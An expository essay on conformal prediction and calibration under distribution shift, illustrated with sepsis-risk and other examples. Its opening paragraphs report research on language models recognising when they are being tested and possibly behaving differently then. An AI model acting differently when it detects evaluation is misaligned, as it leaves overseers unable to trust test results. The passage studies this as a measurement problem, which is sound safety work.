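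It is less clear how much recognition changes behaviour. *EvalDetectBench* did not measure this, though it cites experiments in which altering a model's internal signal for being tested changed the model's safety-relevant behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites evidence that the effect may be limited. One study found a compliance gap of more than 1% in only five of 25 models, and another found that awareness stated in the output had a limited effect on behaviour.

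These results suggest that a model that behaves perfectly whenever it detects a test is an extreme example. But they do not restore the guarantee, because a developer must still assume that recognizing a test does not change the particular model's behavior. Test prompts alone cannot confirm this, since they don't show how the model behaves on other prompts.

### Testing for a change

If the hospital keeps observing outcomes while it uses a model, it can test whether new cases are exchangeable with the old ones. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) does this with conformal test martingales, which track the capital of a gambler who bets against exchangeability.

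1. Each case gets a score, such as its outcome minus the model's prediction.
2. The hospital computes the share of cases so far with a lower score, breaking ties at random. This is the case's p-value. If the cases are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.
3. The gambler starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it after each case by 1 + ε(p − 0.5), where ε is 1 to bet on high p-values, −1 to bet on low ones and 0 to sit out. The factor averages 1 for uniform p-values, so the bet is fair.
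4. The hospital raises an alarm when the capital reaches a threshold c.

Ville proved that a gambler who starts with 1 and bets at fair odds has a probability of at most 1/c of ever reaching c. A threshold of 100 therefore limits the probability of a false alarm to 1%, however long the hospital keeps testing. If the outcomes start to exceed the predictions and every p-value is 0.9, the capital grows by a factor of 1.4 per case and passes 100 after 14 cases. In practice, the gambler does not know which way to bet, so Vovk and colleagues spread the capital over all three values of ε and keep moving a little of it between them.

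The gambler must see only the p-values, because a bet based on the full data could never gain or lose anything if it had to be fair under every exchangeable distribution (*Betting on Moments*, 2026).

Vovk and colleagues tried the method on a large change in the data. They trained models to predict the quality of white wines, ran the test on 1,000 more white wines and then switched to red. The median delay before an alarm ranged from 27 to 721 red wines, depending on the score and the alarm rule. The fastest score measured how far a wine's chemical properties were from those of the nearest training wine, without using quality ratings. Scores based on prediction errors took longer, with medians from 51 to 156 for signed errors and from 81 to 721 for absolute errors. With the slowest combination, at least a quarter of the runs raised no alarm within 1,000 red wines.

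The choice of score also determines which changes the test can detect. A test that uses only the features cannot detect that patients with the same features now have a higher risk. A test that uses prediction errors can miss a change in the mix of patients if the model still predicts well, though Vovk and colleagues see this as an advantage because the model then doesn't need retraining. Calculating prediction errors also requires outcomes, which take two days for sepsis and may take years for a loan.

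A change is harder to detect if it comes late. The gambler usually loses while the cases remain exchangeable. In simulations by Vovk and colleagues, the median capital after a million cases was 10⁻¹⁷²⁰. After a change, the gambler must first win back these losses. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) gives an example in which the logarithm of the capital falls by about 0.041 per case before the change and can rise by at most 0.459 per case after it. The delay is therefore at least 9% of the time before the change, or 90,000 cases if the change comes after a million. The actual delay would be far longer, because an average case just after the change would raise the logarithm by only about 0.041.

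Vovk and colleagues avoid this problem with two older alarm rules, CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts, which compare the gambler's current capital with its earlier values. These rules guarantee an average of at least c cases before a false alarm, but false alarms can still come early. In simulations without a change and with c set to a million, Shiryaev–Roberts took 1.1 million cases on average to raise a false alarm, but a quarter of the false alarms came within 320,000. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas show that both rules can also take on the order of √c cases to detect a change.

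Their own method starts a new gambler at every case and combines the results, so recent evidence doesn't have to make up for old losses. It keeps the distribution-free limit on false alarms, and its delay grows only with the logarithm of the time before the change. In the example with a million cases, the delay would be roughly 340 cases instead of more than 90,000. The limit on false alarms holds at every sample size, but the delay result is asymptotic, so 340 is only an approximation. Earlier simulations in *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) were more favorable to the original approach, with average delays comparable to those of detectors given approximate knowledge of both distributions.

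During each of these delays, the hospital relies on a guarantee that no longer holds. The absence of an alarm is also weak evidence that the cases are exchangeable, because a change may be too recent or too small to detect, or may not affect the chosen score. For a language model, a test that compared evaluation prompts with real ones would probably raise an alarm quickly, since the two are so easy to tell apart. But that alarm would not show whether the model behaves differently in real use. Somebody would have to check that by judging its replies to real users.

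## Guarantees for shifted or dependent data

When new cases differ from the calibration cases, a guarantee needs an assumption other than exchangeability. The weaker that assumption is, the less the hospital can guarantee or the more resources it needs.

| What the hospital assumes | What it can guarantee | Sample sizes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the mix of patients changes, by known weights | Same coverage, or approximate calibration | Finite samples | Fewer effective cases |
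| The same, but with estimated weights | Approximate calibration | Only in the limit | Assumptions about the weights |
| The shift is smaller than a known limit | A higher bound on failures | Finite samples | Larger sets, and a limit nobody can check |
| Nothing | A long-run average error rate | Informative only after many cases | Prompt outcomes, and no guarantee for any single case |

### Reweighting the calibration cases

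Under covariate shift, the mix of patients changes, but patients with the same record keep the same risk. Let w(x) be the frequency of record x at a second hospital divided by its frequency at the first. The first hospital can approximate the second's mix of patients by weighting each of its own patients by w(x).

In the earlier example, half the patients who scored 2% at the first hospital had a 0.5% risk of sepsis and half had a 3.5% risk, while 90% of those at the second had the higher risk. The weights are therefore 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for lower-risk records and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for higher-risk ones. Among 1,000 such patients at the first hospital, we expect 2.5 sepsis cases in the lower-risk half and 17.5 in the other. The weighted frequency is

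(0.2 × 2.5 + 1.8 × 17.5) / (0.2 × 500 + 1.8 × 500) = 3.2%,

which is the correct rate for the second hospital.

Gupta and colleagues prove a guarantee for uniform-mass binning with such weights. If the hospital knows the weights exactly and they all lie between L and U, then with probability at least 1 − α, every bin's weighted frequency is within

c (U/L)² √( B ln(6B/α) / (2n) )

of the true frequency at the second hospital, where c is a fixed constant. This holds for every distribution of the calibration cases and every sample size above a minimum that also grows with (U/L)². Weights between 0.5 and 2 multiply the error bound by 16, so the hospital would need 256 times as many patients to get back to the original bound.

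The true loss of precision is probably much smaller. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) uses a rule of thumb for the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which gives 610 for the 1,000 patients in the example. For weights between 0.5 and 2, the effective sample size is always at least 64% of the actual sample size, which would widen a margin of error by at most a quarter.

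Tibshirani and colleagues use the weights to correct prediction sets. In the Venn–Abers proof, each case was equally likely to be the new one, but under covariate shift this probability is proportional to w(x). The hospital therefore gives each calibration patient's value of s that patient's share of the total weight, and gives the new patient's share to an infinite value. The threshold is the smallest value for which the shares at or below it add up to at least 1 − α. If the weights are exactly right, the set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α at every sample size.

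A new patient of a rare kind can make the set useless. With 99 calibration patients of weight 1 and α = 0.1, any new patient with a weight above 11 has more than a tenth of the total weight, so the set must include every label. If the first hospital never treated newborns, no finite weights can make its data represent the newborns at the second.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections. They created a shift by resampling the test cases with known weights, and repeated the experiment 5,000 times with a coverage target of 90%.

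| Method | Average coverage |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal, no shift | 90.2% |
| Ordinary conformal, shifted test cases | 82.2% |
| Weighted conformal, true weights | 90.8% |
| Weighted conformal, estimated weights | 91.0% |

Coverage varied more between trials with weighting than without a shift, and the smaller effective sample size accounted for the difference.

### Estimated weights

A hospital rarely knows the weights, but it can estimate them without any outcomes from the second hospital by training a classifier to tell the two hospitals' records apart. Each record's weight is proportional to the odds that it came from the second hospital. If the classifier gives a record a 75% probability of coming from there, those odds are 3 to 1.

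Gupta and colleagues prove that binning with estimated weights is asymptotically calibrated if the largest error in the weights shrinks to zero. They point out that estimating the weights this well always requires assumptions about the distributions. Estimating the weights was easy in the wing-section test because the shift had exactly the form that one of the two classifiers, a logistic regression, assumes. The other, a random forest, sometimes gave a probability of 1 and therefore an infinite weight, so Tibshirani and colleagues capped its probabilities at 99%.

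Even perfect weights do not help if patients with the same record now have a different risk, perhaps because a more dangerous strain of bacteria has arrived. The hospital would need outcomes from the new patients to correct for this, and with enough of them it could recalibrate directly.

Weights can also correct for a change in how common the event is, as long as patients with and without sepsis each still look like earlier patients in the same group. Angelopoulos and colleagues credit Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) with the conformal version of this method. If an epidemic raises the sepsis rate from 2% to 6%, septic patients get a weight of 0.06/0.02 = 3 and the others get 0.94/0.98 = 0.96. A calibrated risk of 20% then becomes 0.6/(0.6 + 0.96 × 0.8), or 44%.

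The standard weighted method also requires a test distribution that does not depend on the calibration data, as *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) explains. A laboratory violates this condition when it fits a model and then tests only the molecules the model rates highly. Fannjiang and colleagues derived weights for this kind of feedback in 2022.

### A limit on the size of the shift

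If the hospital cannot describe the shift, it may still be willing to assume that the shift is small. The usual measure is the total variation distance, which *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) defines as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event:

d = sup over all events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

A failure of the system is an event, so if its probability is at most α under the calibration distribution P, it is at most α + d under the new distribution Q. This holds for any system and any sample size.

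When d is 0.01, an α of 0.1 rises only to 0.11, but a certified failure rate of 0.0001 rises to 0.0101, about a hundred times higher. Certifying the original rate with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 cases without a failure. After the shift, those cases support no stronger bound than about 300 failure-free cases from the new distribution would.

The bound is also nearly exact. Suppose 1% of new cases are of a kind that never occurred before, and the system fails on all of them and on 0.01% of the rest. The failure rate is then 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 ≈ 0.0101.

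This problem doesn't arise if we assume instead that no combination of case type and outcome becomes more than twice as common. The failure rate can then at most double, from 0.0001 to 0.0002. But this assumption rules out any new type of case, however rare.

Shifts can be much larger than 0.01 even when people try to avoid them. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which researchers built new test sets for two image benchmarks by following the original procedures. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by more than 11 percentage points. Since a correct answer is an event, the distance between the old and new images was at least 0.11.

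A hospital can show in this way that d is large, but it cannot show that d is small without further assumptions. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls estimating d impractical without the distributions' densities. The list argument from Barber's impossibility proof suggests that estimating d from samples alone can be impossible. If no record recurs, samples from two enormous populations with no record in common can look like two samples from the same population, although d is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

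For prediction sets, the hospital needs to consider only events of the form "s is at most q". The largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for such an event is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which can be far smaller than d. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) gives an example where the total variation bound on the loss of coverage is 2, which is uninformative because coverage can't fall by more than 1, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov bound still allows a set with 90% coverage in the limit.

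With 1,000 labelled cases from each distribution, the hospital could also estimate this distance to within a few percentage points. But that error is far too large for a guarantee of 0.0001, and the hospital could instead use the new labelled cases as a calibration set.

### Giving recent cases more weight

If the distribution drifts slowly, recent cases resemble the next one more than old cases do. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, therefore let the analyst give each calibration case a weight between 0 and 1, fixed in advance, and compute a weighted threshold. These weights do not have to match the actual shift. For independent cases, the loss of coverage is at most

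2 Σ w̃ᵢ dᵢ,

where dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distributions of case i and the new case, and w̃ᵢ is case i's share of the total weight, including a weight of 1 for the new case. The bound holds at every sample size, and if the cases are in fact exchangeable, the method loses no coverage.

For example, suppose each case has 0.99 times the weight of the case after it. If the distribution moves by at most ε = 0.0001 per patient, the loss is at most 2ε/(1 − 0.99), or two percentage points. If the distribution instead changed suddenly k patients ago, the loss can be as large as 0.99ᵏ. This makes the bound useless immediately after the change, but the maximum loss falls to 37% after 100 patients and 5% after 300.

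Discounting old cases also limits how strict the guarantee can be. If ρ is the ratio between successive weights, the new patient's own share is at least 1 − ρ, so the sets can exclude a label only if α is at least 1 − ρ. With ρ = 0.99, that rules out any useful guarantee above 99%. Raising ρ allows a smaller α but increases the possible loss from drift. The two together come to at least about

(1 − ρ) + 2ε/(1 − ρ),

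which is never below 2√(2ε). To guarantee a failure rate of 0.0001 with these weights, the hospital would have to assume that the distribution moves by about one part in a billion per patient.

Barber and colleagues tested the method on electricity transfers between two Australian states from 1996 to 1999, again with a target of 90%. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 85.2% of 3,444 values, with most of the shortfall in the middle of the period, when transfers were more erratic. With ρ = 0.99, coverage rose to 89.0% and the intervals became 7% wider on average. When they also fitted the prediction model mainly to recent data, coverage was 89.3% and the intervals were shorter than those from ordinary conformal prediction. When they shuffled the data to make them exchangeable, all three versions covered between 89.9% and 90.8%.

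They also predicted how each US county's Democratic vote changed between 2016 and 2020, using only counties in the Eastern time zone to predict the rest. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 74.3% of counties, which shows that early results on election night can be misleading.

### Dependent cases

The general version of Barber and colleagues' bound allows cases to depend on one another. It replaces 2dᵢ with a measure of how much the joint distribution of all the prediction errors changes when case i and the new case swap places. This measure can be small even if the records themselves are strongly dependent. For example, tomorrow's temperature resembles today's, but the errors of a good weather forecast may be nearly unrelated from one day to the next. Barber and colleagues prove that the measure is small for one model, a correctly specified linear regression with independent noise, where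 it shrinks roughly in proportion to p/√n, with p the number of features.

Clustered cases need different treatment because errors on the same ward may share a cause. In the earlier example with 2,900 patients on 58 wards, the hospital could keep one randomly chosen patient from each ward. If a new ward is exchangeable with the old ones, a random patient from it is exchangeable with the 58 chosen patients. The ordinary conformal guarantee then applies, but no useful set can have guaranteed coverage above 58/59, or 98.3%. Using the other 2,842 patients can make the threshold more stable, but it can't raise this limit, which depends on the number of wards.

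### Preparing for the worst shift

Cauchois and colleagues enlarge prediction sets until they have the required coverage, 1 − α, under every distribution within a chosen distance of the calibration distribution. Let g(β) be the lowest probability that any of those distributions gives to an event whose probability under the calibration distribution is β. The hospital finds the β for which g(β) = 1 − α and aims for coverage β on the calibration distribution.

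One of the distances they consider is the average of ½(w − 1)², where w is again the ratio of new to old probabilities. If this is at most r, then

g(β) = β − √( 2rβ(1 − β) ),

or zero if that is negative. For a total variation distance of at most d, *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) gives g(β) = β − d, again with a minimum of zero. The next table uses these formulas to calculate how low the failure rate must be before the shift.

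| Failure rate allowed after the shift | d at most 0.01 | r at most 0.05 | No case more than twice as common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 3.9% | 5% |
| 1% | 0% | 0.08% | 0.5% |
| 0.01% | impossible | 0.00001% | 0.005% |

With r = 0.05, keeping the failure rate at or below one in 10,000 after the shift requires a rate of about one in 10 million before it. Certifying that lower rate with 95% confidence would take about 30 million cases without a failure.

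The guarantee holds at every sample size, after a small correction, as long as the true shift is within the chosen radius. Cauchois and colleagues suggest searching the calibration data for large groups of similar cases with poor coverage, then making the radius big enough to protect those groups. They call this method well motivated but "still heuristic". Like Zhou and Wang's repair for unseen groups, it protects a new group only if that group is no harder than those in the calibration set.

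Robust sets can be smaller if the hospital knows more about the shift. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) treats changes in the features separately from changes in the outcomes of patients with the same features. The hospital can then use weights for the first and a worst-case allowance only for the second.

### Calibration on arbitrary sequences

Without any assumption about the data, outcomes may follow any sequence, even one chosen by an opponent. In 1985, Oakes and Dawid showed that no deterministic forecasting rule is calibrated on every sequence. An opponent who knows the rule can compute each forecast in advance, then make the event happen if the forecast is below 50% and prevent it otherwise. For every forecast value, the event's observed frequency then differs from the forecast by at least 50 percentage points.

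Foster and Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster can avoid this by choosing forecasts partly at random. The opponent may know the probability of each possible forecast but must choose the outcome before seeing which one the forecaster draws. Under these conditions, some randomized rule is calibrated in the limit on every sequence of outcomes, with probability approaching 1.

A simple version uses forecasts of 0%, 1%, 2% and so on up to 100%. For each value, the forecaster records how far the number of events has exceeded or fallen short of the number predicted. Events can never fall short of a 0% forecast or exceed a 100% forecast, so unless some value has no error so far, there must be two neighbouring values, such as 49% and 50%, where the lower has had too many events and the higher too few. The forecaster picks between them at random, with probabilities that balance the two errors. Whatever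 the opponent does, an outcome that increases one error tends to reduce the other. The one-point gap leaves a small error, which a finer grid reduces.

Forecasts can be calibrated in this sense and still be uninformative. Against the opponent above, the forecaster could end up forecasting 49% or 50% every day.

Convergence is also slow. Foster and Vohra's method has a total calibration error of order T^(2/3) after T forecasts. Ignoring constants, the average error is 0.1 after 1,000 forecasts and 0.01 after a million. In 2024, Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues proved that, for the worst possible sequence, the exponent can be reduced slightly below 2/3 but not below about 0.54. The improvement is too small to matter for a hospital.

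### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, obtain a long-run guarantee for prediction sets without randomising. Their method changes the working error rate αₜ after every case:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the last set missed the true label and 0 otherwise. With a target of α = 0.1 and their step size γ = 0.005, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which makes the next set larger. A hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss.

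For every sequence and every T, the average error rate over the first T cases differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ).

If α₁ = 0.1, this is 0.18 after 1,000 cases and 0.002 after 100,000. The proof is short. When αₜ falls below 0, the set includes every label and cannot miss, and when αₜ exceeds 1, the set is empty and must miss. So αₜ always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up all the changes to αₜ gives

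number of misses = αT + (α₁ − αₜ₊₁)/γ, with t = T,

and the last term is bounded because αₜ is.

With these settings, the number of misses can exceed αT by at most 21 but fall short of it by up to 181. After 1,000 cases, the error rate is therefore at most 12.1%, which is lower than the 28% limit obtained by adding 0.18 to 0.1.

### What a long-run average allows

A limit on total misses still allows many to occur in a row. Suppose conditions change suddenly and every new value of s is larger than any in the calibration set, which the hospital does not update. Starting from αₜ = 0.1, the method misses the true label for 23 patients in a row before αₜ falls below zero. It then includes every label for several patients, until αₜ rises above zero and it misses again. From then on, about 90% of the sets are useless because they contain every label, and the rest miss the true label, yet the method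 still meets its 90% coverage guarantee.

The burst of errors can be much longer after an easy period. If every set is right for 1,800 patients, αₜ climbs from 0.1 to 1. If conditions then change in the same way, the sets can be wrong for more than 220 patients in a row. The error rate over the whole period is only about 11%, but the patients who arrive just after the change get no protection.

With a stricter target of α = 0.0001, α₁ = 0.0001 and the same step size, one miss lowers αₜ to about −0.0049, and each hit raises it by only 0.0000005. The method therefore includes every label for the next 9,800 cases. A system that acts only when its prediction set contains a single outcome would in effect shut down after each miss. A smaller step size shortens the shutdown but permits more misses before it begins.

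Gibbs and Candès also study single time steps, assuming that the environment follows a stable random process. In the best case, the mean squared difference between the actual and target error rates is then at most about 2.4√Δ, where Δ is the average change per step in the ideal working rate. Even a Δ of 0.0001 allows a typical difference of about 16 percentage points. The actual difference may be much smaller, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

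Gibbs and Candès got more encouraging results on real data, where they predicted the daily volatility of share prices and measured coverage over windows of 500 trading days. A fixed threshold failed badly for some shares, including those of the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method's coverage stayed within the range expected from independent errors at a rate of 10%. However, 20 extra misses in a row would lower a window's coverage by only four percentage points, so the windows could hide the kind of burst of misses that matters most for safety. The adaptive method's coverage also swung much further from 90% when they used a score that did not divide prediction errors by the predicted volatility.

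The method also requires feedback on whether each set contained the true outcome before it makes the next one. This feedback is available daily for share prices, but sepsis outcomes take two days. If the hospital admits 500 patients a day, about 1,000 can arrive after a change before any of their outcomes affects αₜ. Gibbs and Candès leave delayed outcomes as an open problem.

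## The argument that safety-critical uses require distribution-free guarantees

The claim that some fields need distribution-free guarantees takes up one hedged sentence in the paper by Gupta and Ramdas, who write that certain safety-critical fields "may require" calibration methods that hold up whatever distribution the data come from. They count medicine and finance as safety-critical, but they don't argue for the claim. An argument for it would need roughly these premises:

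1. A wrong probability near a decision threshold causes harm that later successes do not offset.
2. Nobody can defend a model of the data well enough, and its misfit may not show in the data.
3. The sample is finite, and nothing bounds its distance from the limit.
4. The distribution-free guarantee is tight enough to act on.
5. The calibration cases represent those met in use.

Premise 1 is the reason for wanting any guarantee. Premise 2 rules out model-based guarantees, and premise 3 rules out asymptotic ones. If premise 4 or 5 is false, a distribution-free guarantee may be no more useful than a model-based or asymptotic one.

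### Harm that later successes do not offset

Suppose the hospital discharges patients whose risk of sepsis is below 2%. A threshold like this comes from comparing expected losses. Let an extra night in hospital be a loss of one unit, which includes the use of the bed and the risk of catching an infection there, and let sending home a patient who then develops sepsis be a loss of 50 units. The expected loss from discharging a patient with risk p is 50p units, which is less than one unit if p is below 2%.

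By this reckoning, small errors near the threshold do little harm. If the hospital reports 1.9% for patients whose true risk is 2.1%, it discharges them at an average loss of 1.05 units instead of 1. More generally, if the reported probability is within ε of the truth, a wrong decision adds at most 50ε units to the average loss. Reporting 1.9% for patients whose true risk is 12% is much worse, adding an average of five units per patient.

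The usual measures of accuracy can miss such mistakes. *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice*, a paper on choosing between two treatments, points out that statisticians' usual loss functions are based more on tradition and convenience than on the losses people suffer from actual decisions. Reporting 1.5% instead of 5% adds only about 0.001 to a model's squared error for the patients concerned. In the discharge decision, the same mistake adds 1.5 units of loss per patient, more than the loss from an extra night.

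The strongest objection to premise 1 is that expected-utility reasoning accounts for harm and doubt without any guarantee. A doctor who is 90% confident that a patient's risk is 1.5%, and gives the other 10% to a risk of 5%, gets a weighted average of 1.85%, so she discharges the patient. If the worse possibility were 8%, the average would be 2.15% and she would keep the patient in. If she thinks 50 units understates the harm of a missed case of sepsis, she can use 500, which lowers the threshold to 0.2%.

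The premise is more plausible if it means only that the hospital should limit how often serious mistakes happen, whatever it gains elsewhere. A defender might make the stronger claim that no number of comfortable nights at home makes up for one death. If that were literally true, the threshold would be zero and the hospital could never send anyone home. A distribution-free guarantee would not help, because it also permits failures.

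Even in this weaker form, the premise conflicts with judging a model by its average record. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) offers a theoretical justification for the psychologist Paul Meehl's finding that statistical rules predict better than clinicians. Recht argues that the result depends on evaluating individual predictions and decisions only on average. Someone who rejects that standard will not be satisfied by a model's better average.

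Marginal guarantees have the same weakness, since they are averages too. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (2026) warns that an average guarantee can be "dangerously misleading" in safety-critical settings, because safe decisions elsewhere can hide the risk of a dangerous action such as surgery. For example, if a policy discharges a fifth of patients and harms 1% of all patients, up to 5% of the discharged patients could be harmed. For problems with finitely many actions, the paper proposes a separate guarantee for each action. Premise 1 supports these per-action guarantees much better than it supports the ordinary conformal guarantee.

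### Can anyone defend a model of the data?

Barber's tutorial *Quantifying Predictive Uncertainty Without Distributional Assumptions Via Conformal Prediction* gives the main reason for premise 2. An analyst who relies on an assumption can test it, but the test may be guaranteed to detect violations only under a further assumption, and testing that one raises the same problem.

Small samples make this worse. Suppose a fitted curve predicts a 1.5% risk of sepsis for a group of patients whose true rate is 3%, and the hospital tests the curve on 200 of them. The expected number of sepsis cases is three if the curve is right and six if it is wrong. A test with at most a 5% chance of rejecting a correct curve needs at least seven cases to reject this one, so it misses the error about 60% of the time. With 1,000 patients, it would miss the error less than 10% of the time.

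The second figure also weakens the premise. A calibration curve estimates how often the outcome occurs among patients with similar scores, and a hospital with enough data can check this by counting. Misfit is much harder to detect in a model of each patient's own probability, because Barber's theorem applies there.

The best objection to premise 2 is that some assumptions come from knowledge of the subject. No doctor would believe that risk could jump between 0 and 1 from one record to the next, as it did in Hospital B. Engineers know roughly how hard a car can brake, because tyre grip is limited. In the cruise-control simulation, a controller that planned for the hardest possible braking would have stayed safe however the lead driver behaved, even in ways that never occurred in the calibration data, whereas a conformal threshold does not give this protection. Premise 2 is far less convincing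 for physical limits like this than for a curve that somebody chose because it was easy to fit, though both count as "model-based".

Proponents reply that clinical knowledge rarely concerns the assumption in question. Clinicians know something about how infection affects blood pressure, but not whether the logit of a neural network's score is linearly related to the logit of the true frequency, as Platt scaling assumes. The scores also depend on the network's training data and architecture, so a curve that fitted the last version may not fit the next one.

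Premise 2 can also be used against its own argument. If nobody can defend a model of the data, it is unclear how anyone can defend the claim that next year's patients are independent draws from last year's distribution. That claim is also an assumption about the data, and the hospital can check only parts of it, as the tests for change showed. Defenders of the argument need a reason to trust assumptions about sampling more than assumptions about the distribution's shape.

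A partial reason to prefer distribution-free guarantees is that a hospital can sometimes make the sampling assumption true by design, for instance by choosing its calibration patients at random from everyone admitted this month, but it cannot make the relation between scores and frequencies follow a logistic curve. However, the hospital can only sample patients it has already admitted, and the guarantee is supposed to cover those who arrive later.

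### What a finite sample leaves open

It is too strong to say that nothing bounds a sample's distance from the limit. For averages of independent outcomes, the Berry–Esseen theorem bounds the error of the normal approximation at every sample size. If the event has rate p, no cumulative probability is off by more than about

0.47 × [p² + (1 − p)²] / √(np(1 − p)).

For a 1% event and 10,000 patients, the bound is 0.047. An interval that uses the true standard error, as Wilson's does, can miss on either side, so the bound applies twice and coverage is at least 95% minus 9.4 points, or 85.6%. With 100 patients the bound is 0.47, and the guaranteed coverage is about 1%. The theorem therefore contradicts the premise as stated, but it guarantees almost nothing to a hospital with a rare event and a small sample. Exact intervals are available for a yes-no event, so there is little reason to use the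 theorem there.

In *What is conformal prediction and why should we care about it?*, Cherian, who supports conformal prediction, raises a subtler objection by comparing the conformal threshold with the obvious one. For 90% coverage with 100 calibration cases, the obvious threshold is the 90th smallest error, which gives average coverage of 90/101, or 89.1%. Conformal prediction uses the 91st, which gives 90.1%. So the finite-sample guarantee adds one percentage point, while coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about three points. As the number of calibration cases, n, grows, the correction shrinks in proportion to 1/n and the variation only in proportion to 1/√n.

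Cherian concludes that the correction matters most for extreme thresholds and small calibration sets. Both are common in safety work. With a 99% coverage target and 100 calibration cases, the uncorrected threshold gives average coverage of 98.0%, so failures are twice as frequent as intended, while the conformal threshold gives 99.0%. With 1,000 cases, the average failure rate is 1.1% for the uncorrected threshold and 1.0% for the conformal one.

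He also concedes that methods with exact average coverage are not very practical if their coverage for a particular calibration set can be far from that average. For split conformal prediction, Duchi (2025) gives new arguments that coverage given the calibration data is close to its target with high probability. But coverage still varies from one calibration set to another, and only a larger sample or a more cautious threshold deals with this.

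Premise 3 also doesn't rule out every alternative to distribution-free guarantees. The t-interval holds at every sample size if the data are normal, and so does the second guardrail of Bengio and colleagues if the prior gives the true theory enough weight. The argument needs premise 2 as well to rule these out.

### One discharge decision

A hospital has three pieces of evidence about the sepsis risk of a patient who is ready to leave. Platt scaling estimates the risk at 1.5%. Uniform-mass binning gives the same estimate, with ε = 0.1. None of 300 earlier patients in the same low-risk group developed sepsis.

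| Evidence | What it guarantees | Assumption | Is the risk below 2%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled estimate of 1.5% | Nothing at this sample size | The curve has the right shape | Yes, if the estimate is accurate |
| Binned estimate of 1.5%, ε = 0.1 | Bin's rate is between 0 and 11.5%, with 90% confidence | i.i.d. cases | Unknown |
| No events in 300 cases | Group's rate is at most 1%, with 95% confidence | i.i.d. cases, and a group chosen in advance | Yes, for the group |

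The scaled estimate supports discharge, which would remain the right choice unless the true frequency were more than a third higher than reported. But the method doesn't guarantee any limit on the error, so a doctor who uses it is relying on the curve or on past experience with it.

The binned estimate cannot justify discharging any patient, because even a bin in which nobody had sepsis could have a true rate of 10%. A hospital that discharged only patients whose upper limit was below 2% would therefore keep everyone. Keeping patients in hospital carries a loss too. If the true rate is 1.5%, the loss from keeping 1,000 such patients is 1,000 units, compared with 750 from discharging them. A car that brakes whenever its upper limit for danger is high can also cause harm, since the driver behind may not stop in time.

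This failure is due to the size of ε, and a distribution-free method can do better. If the hospital fixes one bin in advance and observes 36 cases of sepsis among 2,400 patients, the rate is again 1.5%, and the exact 95% upper limit is just under 2%. Gupta and Ramdas hope that distribution-free guarantees will adapt to real data and give meaningful bounds. A meaningful bound for a 2% threshold takes thousands of patients with similar scores, while a few hundred per bin are enough for ε = 0.1.

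The 300 event-free cases are the strongest evidence for discharge. If the group's rate is at most 1%, the expected loss from discharging its members is at most half a unit per patient. These cases also cast doubt on the scaled estimate. If every patient in the group had a 1.5% risk, we would expect 4.5 events among 300 patients, and the probability of seeing none would be about 1%. Either the curve overestimates the risk for this group, or this patient is at higher risk than most of its members.

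The second possibility matters because the bound applies to the group's overall rate, not to each patient's risk. A group in which 5% of patients have a 20% risk and the rest have none also has a rate of 1%. A low bound for the group is therefore no reason for a doctor to ignore the fact that this patient has just had major surgery. The bound also holds only if the hospital defined the group before looking at the outcomes. If it searched its records for any 300 patients without sepsis, it would almost certainly find them, even if the overall rate were 10%.

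So whether premise 4 is true depends on the question and the amount of data. It is false for the binned estimate and true for the group, although both guarantees are distribution-free and concern the same patient.

### Recht's criticisms and the replies

Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, criticised conformal prediction more generally in a series of blog posts in early 2024. In *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?* (2024), Jessica Hullman summarises his objections and answers several of them.

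One complaint is that researchers care about having a guarantee but pay too little attention to whether the resulting prediction sets are useful. A method can guarantee 95% coverage with only two calibration cases, but only by including every possible outcome in every set, which makes the guarantee worthless. Angelopoulos and Bates accept the general point. *The ML uncertainty revolution is … now?* quotes them as saying that the guarantee always holds, but the usefulness of the sets depends on the score function.

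Recht also argues that people can often correct a bad decision later. In that case, he writes, "it almost doesn't matter if your prediction bands were correct", and a single best prediction followed by further action is nearly optimal. This challenges premise 1, since later successes offset a mistake that someone can correct.

In a comment on Hullman's post, the statistician Andrew Gelman replies that this depends on the stakes. An analyst making a long series of small decisions can adapt and work with expected values, but uncertainty matters much more for one big decision with little chance to adapt. Another commenter adds that many medical decisions leave little room for correction, because the choices available after a wrong diagnosis are usually worse than the original ones. The discharge decision leaves some room, since a patient who falls ill at home can come back, but sepsis progresses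 quickly and some patients will return too late.

Hullman agrees with Recht about all the limitations but doesn't think they settle the matter. No method captures all the uncertainty, she argues, so the value of any method depends on how people use it and what they would use otherwise. Her example is a doctor using a neural network to help diagnose a skin condition. A set of possible diagnoses might remind a hurried doctor of one she had overlooked, or distract her with ones that don't apply. In a later post, *conformal prediction and people* (2024), Hullman adds that quantified uncertainty is always incomplete but often better than an estimate alone.

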